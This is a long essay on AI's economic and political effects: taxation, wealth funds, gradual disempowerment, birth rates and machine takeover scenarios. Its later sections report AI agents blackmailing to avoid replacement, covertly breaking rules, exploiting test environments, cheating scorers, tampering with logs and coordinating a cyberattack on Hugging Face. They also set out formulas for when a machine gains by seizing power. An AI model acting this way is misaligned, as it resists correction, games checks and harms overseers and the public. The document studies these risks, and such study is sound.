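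Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing robots at this stage, because a yearly charge on every factory robot would discourage firms from buying machines that make goods cheaper. They would rather tax robot services sold to consumers, such as home cleaning. Taxing the robots themselves could be justified if it led inventors to design tools that help workers instead of replacing them, but Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that this works only while human labour still has substantial value.

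The second stage begins when AI systems own or control most capital and use it for purposes of their own. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government to someone harvesting a growing tree, who gets more now by cutting more but leaves less to grow. Suppose the tax takes a fraction t of machine capital each year, including that year's growth, and gives it to people. Suppose also that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and that people value well-being next year at β times as much as well-being now. The best tax maximises

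ln t + (β ÷ (1 − β)) × ln(1 − t),

where the first term stands for the benefit of harvesting more now and the second for the growth this costs later. The answer is t = 1 − β. With β at 0.96, a typical estimate, the tax is 4 per cent a year.

The levy takes more than four-fifths of the growth in machine capital if that capital grows by 5 per cent a year before tax, and about a quarter if it grows by 20 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood put the best rate at about 11 per cent under different assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption. At either rate, people's income rises in step with the machine economy, so they can keep bidding for land. A basic income fixed in today's money would not give them this protection. However, the calculation assumes that a government can make the machines or their owners pay.

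Timing a capital tax is difficult too. Albrecht warns that while people still work, a tax on capital leaves them with fewer machines to work with and so lowers their wages. *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel, 2024) describes the general dilemma. A standard theorem puts the ideal tax on capital at zero before anyone has saved, but once people have made all their decisions about saving, a tax can no longer discourage saving. A surprise levy just after AGI arrived would therefore do little economic damage. But investors can anticipate such a levy, and would invest less or move their money beforehand.

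Governments could avoid part of the problem by buying shares early. Korinek and Lockwood describe a public wealth fund as a kind of insurance. Its returns will probably rise if AI transforms the economy and wage tax revenue disappears. If AI disappoints, the fund earns modest returns, but governments can still tax wages. A large fund can also invest in private companies that ordinary savers can't. Trammell and Patel remark that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in the AI company xAI, while an American with a workplace pension account cannot.

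A fund has to reinvest much of what it earns to keep its share of all capital. If it started with 10 per cent and paid out its entire profit while private capital grew by 15 per cent a year, it would own less than 1 per cent after 20 years. Politicians under pressure to raise the dividend might find it hard to reinvest enough.

Universal basic capital would give the shares to individuals, which makes it harder for a later government to take them all back. But people can sell them. When Russia handed out privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, many citizens sold theirs for very little, and a few buyers built up large holdings. Banning sales of the shares while letting people spend the income would prevent this, but would make things somewhat harder for people who urgently need cash. Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to share exceptional profits, but such promises are voluntary.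 Restrepo raises the possibility of treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns.

Shares and taxes protect people only if the income they provide keeps up with the price of necessities. A more direct method would be to reserve enough land and energy for everyone and forbid the sale of either to machine businesses. People could then live in a real version of Restrepo's imaginary zone without AGI, with its own fields and power supply, and support themselves even if their labour were worth nothing outside it.

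Setting aside enough energy to feed people would be a small sacrifice. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 0.8 terawatts of food energy, while the world economy now uses roughly 20 terawatts. Setting aside enough land would be a larger sacrifice, because crops capture little of the sunlight that falls on them and farming already takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land. Factory-made food might greatly reduce the land needed, but people would then depend on the factories.

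Reserved land also needs protection from ordinary taxes. Economists like taxing land because a tax does not reduce the supply. But if machines bid a $10,000 plot up to $10 million, a 1 per cent tax on its value would rise from $100 to $100,000 a year, and a family living on what it grows there would have to leave. The law would need to exempt a basic plot or return the revenue to everyone in equal shares.

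### When capital moves abroad

The main objection to all these taxes is that capital can leave the country. Albrecht notes that if robots are easy to ship and can be built or operated anywhere, capital will flow to wherever it earns most. Korinek and Lockwood derive their 4 per cent tax for a closed economy. If two countries start with equal stocks of machines that grow at the same rate before tax, and only one imposes the tax, after 20 years it will have 44 per cent as many machines as the other, even if none cross the border. If owners can move their machines, the gap will open much sooner. A government that fears falling behind a military rival may never impose the tax.

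Trammell and Patel conclude that, unless the rich become unusually generous, a steeply progressive global tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. International tax agreements have a mixed record. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, which shows that states can limit tax competition. But in 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions, so such agreements still depend heavily on the country where the largest companies are based.

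A government acting alone can still tax rivers, mineral deposits and sunny plains, because they can't move to another country as robots can. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum and satellite orbits to the scarce resources whose rents a government could tax without discouraging production. If Barnett is right that land and energy will eventually limit growth, the scarcity that severely lowers wages would also make these rents large. With c at 0.1 in his formula, landowners receive a tenth of all output however many machines there are. But such a tax would raise little if machines can do equally well almost anywhere, because no single site would then command much rent.

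Consumption taxes are also fairly hard to avoid by relocating, since a government can charge them where the buyer lives, wherever the robots are. A rich owner can emigrate, but most ordinary customers will stay. These taxes become ineffective only when machines do most of the spending.

A public wealth fund can also keep earning income when machines move abroad, because it can hold shares in foreign companies. It then depends on foreign governments to respect its property, a risk it can reduce but not remove by spreading its holdings across many countries. The threat of machines moving abroad is a strong argument against one country taxing robots or data centres heavily on its own. It is a much weaker argument against land taxes and public funds, which would both do more good if governments set them up while wages still bring in tax revenue.

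These responses do little for a country with few machines, little valuable land and no fund. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones by importing equipment and putting cheap labour to better use. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once machines can replace the labour, except perhaps in countries with the right natural resources. Without such resources, a poor country's government would have almost nothing to tax, and its people would need either a share of revenue collected abroad or foreign assets bought before their wages fell.

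## Slow loss of human influence and human numbers

Land taxes, public funds and reserved plots can support people without wages only while governments want to support them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this willingness could fade, and that markets and culture could also gradually stop serving human needs. In their account, firms, ministries and individuals each hand over tasks because machines do them better or more cheaply. After enough of these decisions, people no longer control the direction of society, even if no machine has plotted against them.

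### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly than usual, to mean how well any system, including a market or a state, gives people what they want. They start from the premise that today's economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned, though nothing guarantees that they will stay so. This is partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they cannot neglect people too badly without harming themselves. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

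The next premise is that capable machines will end this dependence. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Firms therefore mostly make things for people, who mostly pay with their wages. If wages disappear, firms will make things for whoever can still pay, perhaps other automated firms.

Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police, and those people can refuse an order or join a coup. Machines could replace both the taxpayers and the police, and help a government stop a protest before it starts.

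Culture has also depended on people, because beliefs and habits needed human minds to spread, and a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. Machines that write, recommend and converse could remove that limit. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats conversation with machines as the most serious of these changes, because people work out what they value by talking to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of machines helping a pattern of behaviour to spread. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in another company's model.

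Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence runs both ways between voters, the state and companies. Voters can restrain the state and the state can restrain companies, but tobacco companies also spent decades shaping both policy and public attitudes. Taxing machines to support everyone can shift the problem elsewhere, because people then depend on the state more than before, while the state depends on them less. This is a difficulty for the taxes in the previous section. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI by the token (the unit of text a model processes), urges governments to legislate before they lose interest in their citizens, but revenue from such a tax would itself give them a reason to lose interest.

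In the mild version of this conclusion, people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, much as many Indigenous cultures in North America now produce more art than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In the severe version, people can no longer obtain necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think either outcome could be irreversible.

### The test of oil money

Some governments already rely on money their citizens did not earn, so the premise about taxpayers can be tested. Political scientists call these countries rentier states, and most rely on oil.

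Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with its own past and found that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with weaker democracy. The version they published in 2011 used data going back to 1800. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the data and found a change after 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic about as often as other countries. After 1980, countries producing at least $100 worth of oil per person a year became democratic at less than half the rate of other countries. With the threshold at $500, the difference was fivefold. Foreign companies kept most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to this shift in who received the profits.

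Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, examined more than 3,800 major oil fields and found a resource curse only where oil was cheap to extract. They think researchers may agree less than they did a decade earlier. Ross (2018), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, is more confident that some form of the curse exists but accepts that its mechanisms are disputed.

Experiments on the mechanism also conflict. *The participation dividend of taxation* describes a trial across 356 neighbourhoods of a Congolese city, with officials collecting property tax in a random selection of them. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. In games played in Uganda and described by Innovations for Poverty Action, participants who had paid a "tax" were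 13 per cent more likely to punish leaders. However, in *Taxation without Representation?*, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues gave large samples of Ghanaians and Ugandans the chance to sign petitions and donate money for scrutiny of public spending. About half did so, whether the money being spent came from taxes, oil or aid. All three studies measure what citizens demand, but Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about whether a government has to listen, which none of these experiments could test.

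The oil evidence supports a narrower claim than theirs. Andersen and Ross study whether dictatorships become democracies, not whether democracies collapse. Kurtz and Brooks observe in an earlier article that North Sea oil does not seem to have weakened the rule of law in Britain, and that Norway managed its revenue with unusual foresight. Some political scientists think resource money stabilises whatever regime is in place. If so, AI revenue is most dangerous where a government already answers to few people.

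Governments may also find AI profits harder to collect than oil profits. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models Britain and finds that ordinary corporation tax raises almost nothing from AI, because local firms deduct the licence fees they pay for it. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds that, in its main scenario, further automation of public services strains budgets in all but two EU countries. Governments that cannot collect these profits would resemble oil states before the 1970s, with foreign companies taking most of the profit. They would still need their taxpayers, but they might be unable to stand up to the companies.

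However, oil revenue replaces only taxes. The rulers of oil states still need people to guard them and run the ministries. Machines might do that work as well, so the danger may be greater in countries where the government controls the machines than it has been in oil states.

### Protest, conflict and reinterpretation

People in the gradual scenarios put up very little resistance, which is Jedlička's main complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller harms from AI accumulating until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both accounts treat society as something technology acts on, rather than as a force of its own. The feedback they describe only makes matters worse, but he thinks societies have often corrected themselves through feedback, much as a thermostat brings the temperature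 back towards its setting.

He begins with how people interpret events, because they respond to what they believe is happening. A false rumour that a bank is failing can ruin it by making depositors withdraw their money. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than whom the public blames. Even a prediction of disempowerment may prove false because it alarms people into preventing it.

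Belief can then lead to organised conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent resistance to AI includes hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the 2023 campaign by American screenwriters for rules on its use. Many workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the textile workers did. Jedlička imagines opposing blocs of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy.

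Countries will also take different approaches to AI. The European Union has stricter AI law and stronger social protection than the United States, while China's Communist Party tightly controls both deployment and public debate. Early decisions can last, as Britain's choice of a railway gauge in 1846 did. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global. Psychological differences may divide people further, since some will grow attached to machines while others will resist whatever seems to limit their freedom.

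He calls the possible result a "social singularity", a break in social life that is caused by people expecting superintelligent machines and is strong enough to redirect the machines' development. It could happen before any such machine exists. He does not claim to have a predictive model. He accepts that the gradual scenario might hold for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

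Kulveit and colleagues discuss boycotts, strikes, regulation and revolution, and argue that machines would weaken each of them. The history of protest partly supports this argument. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters won their rules by withholding work that studios could not yet get from machines, so their success shows what workers can achieve while employers still need them.

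Their answer on differences between countries is weaker. They expect states that hold back to lose ground to those that do not, which may be true of armies. But a country can grow more slowly than its neighbours for decades without disappearing, and its voters may prefer that. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a fight over AI, but does not adequately support the assumption that people would win if it came late. Protest will probably achieve most while strikers can still stop production and soldiers can still refuse to fire on them.

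### From powerless people to no people

People could lose their influence and still live in comfort, as they do in Tegmark's scenario. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence, and adds that dependence on machines does not necessarily lead to this.

Others think extinction would soon follow. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance that it would lead to extinction at 50 per cent, through pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination. In most of these cases, he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. For his dates to be right, machines would have to run a complete economy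 of their own within about 15 years. This fits Cotra's estimate of self-sufficiency but not Lee's. It would also leave very little time for the resistance that Jedlička expects.

Oil states provide some evidence against the claim that losing influence would lead to human extinction. Gulf monarchies need little tax from their citizens, yet they pay for schools and hospitals. But their rulers are people, with relatives, religions and reputations to consider, and a machine economy that no human ruled might lack these ties to the population.

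Neglect could kill everyone only if the harm reached even people who grow their own food and never needed a wage. Waste heat could reach them. The Earth absorbs only about 6,000 times as much energy from sunlight as the world economy now uses. If a machine economy doubled its energy use every year, using fuel, fusion or power beamed from space, its waste heat after six years would warm the planet about as strongly as human pollution does now. Three years later, the effect would be eight times as strong. Machines that tolerate heat would have no need to stop, and people without influence could not make them stop. The danger depends heavily on how fast the machine economy grows and whether anyone can still limit it.

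### Fewer births

Humanity could also dwindle peacefully by having too few children. In 2024 the United Nations projected that world population would rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then begin to fall. Women were having about 2.25 children on average, and more than half of all countries were already below 2.1, roughly the number that keeps a population stable. South Korea's rate in 2023 was 0.72. A 2024 Global Burden of Disease study in The Lancet forecast a world average of about 1.6 children per woman by 2100.

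If women have f children each, then each generation is about

f ÷ 2.1

times the size of the one before. Starting from 10 billion people, with 30 years to a generation, a steady rate of 1.6 would leave a million people after about a thousand years. South Korea's rate, applied to the whole world, would do it in under three centuries.

The main weakness of these calculations is that they treat humanity as one population with one birth rate. If a religious community of a million people doubled every 25 years while the other 8 billion people halved every 50, the total would fall to about 750 million after 200 years and then rise, because the community's growth would by then exceed everyone else's decline. Extinction requires every community to have low birth rates for centuries, or communities with high birth rates to keep losing their children to the low-birth-rate world outside. Large families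 also need land, which machines may have made expensive.

Machine companionship might supply that universal cause if people everywhere came to prefer it to partners and children. Some evidence suggests that people form such attachments easily. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with warm, touchable robots that could not speak, and sought comfort from them when their mothers were away. He also reports that AI companions may help some users practise social skills while leaving others less able or less willing to deal with people. But he acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence yet that machines replace human relationships in the long term, and a child taking comfort in a robot is very different from an adult deciding not to have children.

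Timing also counts against machine companionship as a cause of today's low birth rates. Japan's rate fell below replacement in the 1970s and South Korea's in the 1980s, decades before chatbot companions existed. It is better documented that low birth rates lead countries to turn to machines, as in Japan's plans for robots. Robots might even raise birth rates if they took over enough housework and childcare. The link from companionship to extinction is weak at present. Low birth rates are more likely to speed up the loss of human influence by giving ageing countries another reason to automate.

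### Offices reserved for humans

Law and custom already keep some work for people. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) distinguishes roles that rules require a human to fill, such as a judge issuing a ruling, from roles where the public merely expects a human, such as an elected official casting a vote. Legislatures could put that expectation into law before anyone tries to give such a role to an AI. The Albanian government has already claimed to have appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement, which it presented as an anti-corruption measure (*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, 2025).

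Courts have been more cautious. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) finds no country where AI has replaced human judges, and Estonia's justice ministry has publicly denied building a "robot judge". A European association of administrative judges declared in May 2025 that AI should never replace human judges. AI already assists judges, though. Chinese systems draft decisions in simple cases and point out judges' procedural errors. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) reports that some American federal judges have used AI to research and draft opinions, and it expects AI's influence on legislation to grow too.

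Requiring a human to sign a decision does not ensure that a human makes it. A judge who approves 200 machine drafts in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The law could limit the number of cases per judge and require judges to decide a random sample before seeing any draft. If the judges' own decisions became steadily worse than the machine's, the court would at least know how much it had come to depend on the machine. Similar limits could apply to lawmaking. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask machines which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. They suggest requiring AI output to be understandable to people, and a parliament could apply this by refusing any bill that its sponsor cannot explain without help.

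Reserving posts for humans would do the most good where the ability to refuse an unlawful order matters more than skill, as with soldiers, police officers and election officials. A state that still needed these people would remain partly dependent on its population, as it once was for taxes. But a rival with a fully automated army may have an advantage, so the rule would be easier to keep for police than for air defence.

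To protect elections, a constitution can reserve voting, standing for office and political donations for humans. This would stop a company from creating a million machine voters, but stopping machines from persuading human voters would be harder. The European Union's AI Act classes systems meant to influence votes as high-risk and requires human oversight of them, though these requirements have not yet taken effect. Holding more referendums might not help. Kulveit and colleagues warn that direct democracy could leave the state more exposed to problems in the culture.

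They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because each one gives up something valuable, which creates a reason to evade it. They also admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. That is a fair description of the measures as a whole, but a stopgap could still preserve human influence long enough for people to agree on something better.

### Measuring influence before it is gone

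Any such agreement would need some way to tell how much influence people had already lost. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people had given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that machines make, unsupervised spending by AI, and the complexity of new laws.

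Wages would be a poor warning sign. In one scenario that Kulveit and colleagues illustrate, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. A government that waited for wages to fall would have lost much of its time to prepare.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) attempts a more direct measurement, using about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It looks for exchanges that could distort a user's picture of reality, values or actions, and does not treat taking a machine's advice as harmful in itself. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rate rose over time for uncertain reasons. This is useful evidence about individual users but not about institutions, since a parliament could pass laws that nobody understood even if such conversations were rare.

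A better test would be whether people can still take a task back from AI. A ministry or court could work without AI for one week each year and publish how many cases it completed and how many mistakes it made. If the backlog from that week grew every year, the public would learn that officials were losing the ability to take over while some people who remembered how to do the work were still there to train others.

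## Seizure of power by machines, and whether people would survive it

Gradual disempowerment gives people some time to notice and object, but a takeover might not. The best-known argument that machines could seize power comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who set it out in six premises about what will happen by 2070. A shorter version has four:

1. People will build machines that make plans and carry them out.
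2. Some of these machines will have goals that conflict with what people want.
3. Those machines will gain from disabling human control, because people could otherwise stop them.
4. Some of them will have the means to do it.

### From making plans to seizing power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that a machine may be very capable without having goals of its own, but expects people to build goal-directed agents anyway because such agents can do the work of employees. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, similarly argues that if a company's model escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Training that rewards persistence on hard problems also tends to produce persistence in general. Yudkowsky points to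 a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the program it was supposed to break into failed to start, so the model found a fault in the testing system and used it to get the answer.

Machines' goals will almost certainly conflict with people's if small conflicts count. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that a machine which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The takeover argument requires a machine that hardly minds disempowering humanity, or that values something else enough to do it anyway. Known training failures are far less serious, and many involve very simple systems. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Language models understand instructions much better than such systems do. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its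 only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it still refused to give everyone tumours for research. But a model can know what people consider wrong and do it anyway, so its answer to a question is weak evidence of how it would act. Tarsney adds that developers may find it hard to be confident that they have removed an unwanted tendency from an agent before they release it.

The claim that machines gain from disabling human control rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as staying switched on and having resources, help with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this makes machines likely to seize it. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

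Tarsney's framework helps to show when the temptation would be strong. Let a machine's best possible outcome score 1 and its worst 0. Absolute power would secure the best outcome, whatever that happens to be. Let u be the score the machine expects if it keeps obeying people, and p its chance of winning if it attacks. If failure scores 0, an attack pays when

p > u.

A machine that expects a payoff u of 0.9 from obedience should attack only if its chance of winning is above 90 per cent. Anything that raises u, such as legal rights it would lose by attacking, raises the chance of winning it would need. This supports the objection that a machine may lose more than it gains by trying to disempower people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers this objection but still takes the takeover argument seriously. A machine with Thorstad's scruples would also give power won by force a score well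 below 1. Tarsney concludes that convergence may predict little about agents choosing between modest amounts of power, and more about agents that could plausibly get nearly all of it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override a machine as a disadvantage to the machine whatever its goal, and derives this without assuming that goals are drawn at random. If the derivation is right, the machine has an incentive to reduce that ability. Thorstad's objection is about how strong that incentive is.

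People still run the power stations and repair the robots, and some machines might help restrain others. These are good reasons to doubt that machines could seize power in the next few years, but they weaken as people hand over more work. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano compared the machines to ten bad employees for every human being. He thought a society might find ways to keep them in check, but his best guess was that the machines would get what they wanted.

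### What AI agents have done so far

Laboratory tests in 2025 produced some of the behaviour that the argument predicts, though in contrived settings. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked documents when they faced replacement or their goal conflicted with the company's new direction. Anthropic had deliberately left them few other ways to succeed. Later that year, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that extra training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. The training also made the model more likely to remark that it was being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear when the model sees no sign of a test.

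OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone having scripted the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, agents found a general way of cheating on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats, including by tampering with logs.

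None of this suggests that the agents wanted to rule anyone. One commenter on Cotra's personal account of the attack thinks they were simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do it. This is only mildly reassuring, because the takeover argument also starts from machines that have ordinary goals and find human control an obstacle. Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. One agent, quoted in a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged the activity malicious and took no part. The others may therefore also have understood that it was malicious but lacked a motive to refuse.

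Hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack, which is evidence against relying on copies of a model to police one another. The attack is much weaker evidence about whether such agents have the means to take over a country, since computer security is one of these models' strongest skills and the agents did not need to hold territory or keep a power station running. The agents' limits also remain unknown. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. It would examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

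### Why the winners might kill everyone

A machine takeover would lead to a robots-alone future only if no people survived. The philosopher Leonard Dung, replying to a critic of his paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, says that by disempowerment he mainly means perpetual oppression or extinction, so his conclusion covers both outcomes. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) group events that kill all people with those that kill almost all, and present both as avoidable. The difference between the two matters because a few thousand survivors might eventually repopulate the Earth.

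In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people would not survive a superintelligence completely indifferent to them. It could burn plants and animals for energy, and the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the Sun in solar collectors. The Sun offers far more energy than the biosphere, but the machine could take both. People would also be a threat to it, since people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching all of them forever.

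Machines could kill everyone without intending to, and their industry on Earth could do so sooner than a shell built around the Sun. In a comment on the essay, Christiano finds it much more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate. Waste heat alone could do that if energy use kept doubling.

Trade might give an indifferent machine a reason to keep people alive. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, which is probably cheaper than a human cleaner. Weak creatures can therefore have something to sell, and people, unlike ants, can negotiate. Soares answers that a sufficiently capable machine could build a better trading partner from the same matter, including people's bodies.

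### The price of sparing people

Christiano's main objection is that a superintelligence would gain almost nothing by killing people. He estimates the extra resources at between a billionth and a trillionth of what it could eventually have. He guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay it by about a month.

Simple geometry gives a similar figure. Machines expanding at close to the speed of light could reach about 16 billion light years in every direction, and each year of delay puts roughly one more light year out of reach. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share lost per year is about

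3 ÷ 16,000,000,000,

or two ten-billionths. A month costs a twelfth of that. Guarding people would be cheap as well. Carl Shulman, another commenter, argues that several superintelligent police officers for every human would not cost much compared with the energy that keeps the human alive.

Yudkowsky replies that a low price is no reason to pay. The Earth intercepts a share of the Sun's light equal to

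(r ÷ 2d)²,

where r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun. This comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who asks. He could easily afford it, but he would have to want to.

Yudkowsky is right about this, and his point does not contradict Christiano, who says the main question is whether a machine would care about people even slightly. Soares mostly leaves that question aside in his essay. He shows that complete indifference would be fatal, and he confirmed in the discussion that the rest of the case depends on machines being unlikely to care at all.

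### Caring a little

Christiano thinks machines would quite likely care slightly about people. Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year, on protecting the environment, on strangers, and on respecting gods people are fairly sure do not exist. Most people are a little kind to weaker creatures even though evolution was not directed at making them so, whereas developers do reward their models for treating people well.

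In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's concern for people would protect them only if it took exactly the right form. A machine that wanted people to get what they wished for might grant a wish that destroyed everyone. Another might freeze the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or edit people until it liked them better, much as conservationists might remove agonising parasites from nature if they could. One that valued all animals equally might build a paradise for nematode worms. These are only illustrations, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that machines would probably not care about people in any of these ways.

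This is a strong argument that the future would go badly, but a weaker argument for extinction, because people are still alive in several of the examples. Frozen values and a small enclosed world, for instance, are forms of machine rule that people survive. Soares often counts such outcomes as losses because he cares about what humanity could have become, and he told Christiano that he had thought less about whether literally nobody would survive.

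A better objection, from a reader of Ryan Greenblatt's notes on the subject, is that machines would not have taken over if developers had managed to make them care about people, so a takeover is evidence that they don't. This should lower confidence in human survival, but a machine needs far more concern for people to hold back from a takeover than to spare them afterwards. To hold back, it must value people's freedom more than nearly everything it could gain, while sparing them may require giving up only a billionth of that. A badly aligned machine could therefore care enough to spare people but too little to leave them in control.

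*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2025) describes conditions in which machines' slight concern for people would not be enough to keep them alive. One is impatience. A machine that values next year 5 per cent less than this year loses about 0.4 per cent of the value by waiting a month, more than 200 million times the share of reachable space lost through the same delay. But impatient machines would also gain less from a takeover and be more willing to accept a deal. Another condition is carelessness, since organisations seldom get round to their smallest priorities.

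Competition between machine powers is more worrying, because two that could not trust each other might both prefer to spare people but be afraid to slow their growth to do so. If industry doubles every year, a power that pauses for a month falls about 6 per cent behind. If it doubles every week, as Davidson and MacAskill consider possible, the rival ends the month about 20 times as large as the power that paused. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover, but Soares expects one system to win too quickly for a long struggle over resources to develop.

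Many people could also die during the takeover, and machines' slight concern for people would do little to protect them. Failed attempts could be deadly too. Machines that are only just strong enough to win have the most to gain from killing, which could, for example, make their threats credible or prevent a counter-attack. But machines that weak would probably still need human workers, and if they killed everyone before they were self-sufficient, they would eventually break down. An early takeover could therefore kill very many people and still be less likely than a late one to produce a lasting robots-alone future.

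Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people and would have roughly a one in four chance of killing everyone. His reasoning, which is more useful than the figures, implies that survival depends heavily on how many machine powers there are and how closely matched they are. He also notes that some measures could reduce the deaths even if they failed to prevent a takeover in the long run.

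### Bargaining with a machine that has already won

People who have lost all power to a machine have nothing to offer it for sparing them, but people in a world where alignment succeeded might. David Matolcsi proposes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, it should later run many convincing simulations of societies about to build AGI. Whenever a machine takes over inside a simulation and leaves people unharmed, the simulators would reward it with ten real planets. A machine that harms people would get at most a server to run on.

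A machine that had just taken over the real world could not be sure that it was not in one of these simulations. Let q be the probability it gives to being in one. Sparing people costs it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if not, so it should spare them when

10q > 1 − q,

which means when q is above one in eleven. Matolcsi adds that the machine must bind itself permanently before it becomes clever enough to find out the truth. The protection would then last even after it had concluded that its world was real.

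Soares objects that humanity's chance of success may be too small to influence the machine. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which different outcomes occur in different branches of reality. If success needed 75 lucky coin-flips, only about one branch in 4 × 10^22 would contain anyone able to reward the machine. Matolcsi replies that the odds should be counted from 200 years ago, when more outcomes were still possible. Soares also doubts that people in the successful branches would know the goals of a machine in another branch, or would choose to use their resources this way. Matolcsi answers that simulators could watch the machine and give it planets, which are useful for most goals, and that a few committed people could provide them.

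The arithmetic is sound, but q is almost entirely a guess, and nobody could enforce the promise. The scheme also requires a machine that has just taken power to reason about simulations as the people it defeated had hoped. The scheme improves the chance of survival somewhat, but it doesn't justify accepting a higher risk of takeover, and Matolcsi himself warns against complacency.

### Alive under machine rule

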